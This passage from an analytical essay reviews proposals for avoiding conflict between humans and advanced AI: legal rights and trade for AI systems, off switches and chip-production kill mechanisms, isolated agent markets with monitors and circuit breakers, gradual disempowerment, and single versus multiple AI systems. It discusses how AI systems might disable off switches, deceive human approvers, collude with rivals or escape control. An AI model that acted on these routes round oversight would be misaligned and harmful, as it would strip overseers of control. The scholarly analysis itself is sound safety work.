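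Trade also doesn't rule out war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if one side expects the other to attack, its best choice is still to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below one-half. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights before AI systems are dangerous. Doing so would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because humans would be giving something up.

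Some evidence from human societies supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies concern groups of people with similar abilities, and neither side could have replaced the other's work with copies of itself.

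### When AI systems no longer need people

The greatest difficulty for this proposal is that people may run out of things to sell. They could sell their land, energy and computers only once, and after that peace would depend on the value of human work.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people could find paid work even if AI systems did every job better. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of other work, so she gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system short of computing power might similarly pay people to maintain its machines and save its computing time for more valuable work.

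Comparative advantage explains why trade can continue, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Suppose a repair would take an AI system one hour of computing time that could otherwise earn it $50. The system would gain by paying a person less than $50 to do the repair. If computing power became so plentiful that the hour could earn only 50 cents, the system would gain only by paying less than 50 cents. A person who needed $5 of food and energy to do the work could not afford to take the job.

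Salib and Goldstein recognise that much depends on which resource is scarce. If AI systems are short of specialised chips, people are useful because they don't need those chips to live. If the systems are short of energy, people compete with them for it, and the systems may prefer to take it. Salib and Goldstein hope that more capable AI would relieve an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power. That is possible, but a system might first find it easier to take the energy people were using.

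They also suggest ways to ensure that AI systems would lose a lot by attacking. An off switch could deter them even if it worked only some of the time. A mechanism for crippling advanced chip production in an emergency could also deter them, since the loss of production might hurt AI systems far more than people. People would have to keep both mechanisms working even though AI systems would have a strong reason to disable them.

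Rights might even make the problem worse if AI systems used their wealth to become too strong to restrain. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine the rights with duties. These would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, copy themselves freely, keep their activities private, or invest in weapons or political influence. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the system to escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. The duties would restrain AI systems only if overseers could detect violations.

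Humans would also have to give up some of their present advantages. A developer that had to pay damages for destroying an AI system could presumably no longer erase or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights too early is the smaller risk, because people could still control weak systems and would probably unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening attack. The first reason is more convincing than the second, because by the time of an attack the systems might own a large part of the economy.

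### Markets built for safety

AI agents can trade with each other on their owners' behalf without having legal rights. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose special markets for such trade. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has that ability alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company documents, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth put the results together. As such networks grew, they might gain dangerous abilities without anyone noticing, because developers mostly test one system at a time.

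The proposed markets would be largely separate from the open internet, the financial system and essential infrastructure. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. It could build a reputation or put down a deposit to gain access to more valuable work, and it would pay taxes on any harm it caused others. Automatic circuit breakers would stop trading if a failure began to spread. Overseers would look for clusters of agents that together were becoming unusually capable, and the rules could limit the growth of these clusters.

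These market rules would be one of four layers of protection, along with safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation that includes liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers together to be robust if their failures are largely unrelated. That condition is demanding because the monitoring software might, for instance, rely on the same kind of model as the agents, and both could then miss the same problem.

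They identify another weakness themselves, the leakage problem. A market completely cut off from the world is safe but produces little of value, and every connection that makes it useful is also a way for harm to get out. They suggest having people approve important actions before these take effect, but acknowledge that capable agents might deceive those people or work too fast for them. An owner in a hurry would also have a reason to move its agents to a market with looser checks.

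They propose starting with narrow uses that are easy to control and learning from them which connections are safe. This seems sensible and would produce evidence we now lack. But they don't say how to make developers join, which matters because an isolated market restrains only the agents inside it. Deposits and fines give owners a reason to supervise their agents, and Tomašev and colleagues would add regulation to make owners accountable.

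The value of a reputation system would depend on who gave the ratings. Agents that rated their own trading partners might favor those that stayed silent about misconduct, much as Gujarat's factories rewarded lenient auditors.

### Losing influence without a plot

People could lose control even if every agent in such a market obeyed the rules and no AI systems conspired against anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI systems replace human work, companies and governments have less reason to respond to human wishes.

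Suppose two hospitals compete, and one lets AI systems make all its purchasing decisions while the other keeps a committee of doctors. If the first hospital becomes cheaper and faster, the second may have to dismiss its committee to survive. Each hospital's choice is reasonable, and patients may benefit at first. But once no hospital has doctors who understand purchasing, hospitals will find it hard to notice a bad decision and even harder to take the work back. Competition between AI suppliers doesn't solve this, because it helps push the doctors out.

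Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. For example, people with less economic power may have less influence on governments, which could then do less to protect people's place in the economy. This is close to Carlier and Davidson's point that people can gain from every contract and still lose influence over the future.

One reply is that people don't need jobs to keep power if they keep ownership and the vote. Pensioners have both, and governments listen to them. A society could tax AI companies, give every citizen shares in them and reserve some decisions for people. However, property rights and votes only matter if courts and governments enforce them, and that enforcement has so far depended on human officials, police and soldiers. If AI systems did that work, voters would need some other way to make sure that the systems obeyed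 them. Rules against misconduct would therefore not be enough to preserve people's influence, though people would not necessarily lose it.

### One dominant system or several

These difficulties might seem to favour a single AI system that people had made as safe as they could, because it would have no rivals to race against and no partners to conspire with. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein examined the choice between one dominant system and several comparable ones in *The Polarity Problem* (2023).

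The argument for having several AI systems is that rivals can make attacking humans dangerous for the attacker. Suppose an AI system could defeat humanity but would lose a fifth of its strength in doing so. It might accept that loss if it had no rivals. With an equally strong rival, it would be left with 80 units of strength against the rival's 100, so the rival could deter the attack even if it didn't care about people.

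But rival AI systems might make a deal. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. They use the example to explain why humans and AI systems might avoid war, but two AI systems could reason the same way about each other. The argument doesn't guarantee a share for people who are too weak to take part.

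There may also be fewer real rivals than it seems. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of AI copies with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. They think the first AGI might discourage investment in others, which would leave one dominant system without anyone choosing it.

Whether several AI systems are safer than one depends largely on whether one bad system can do irreparable harm before the others stop it. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned. With only one system, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. With ten independent systems, the chance is about 65 per cent if any one of them can cause a disaster alone, but about 0.015 per cent if a disaster requires at least six of them to be misaligned. If all ten have the same flaw or none does, the chance stays at 10 per cent whether a disaster requires one misaligned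 system or six.
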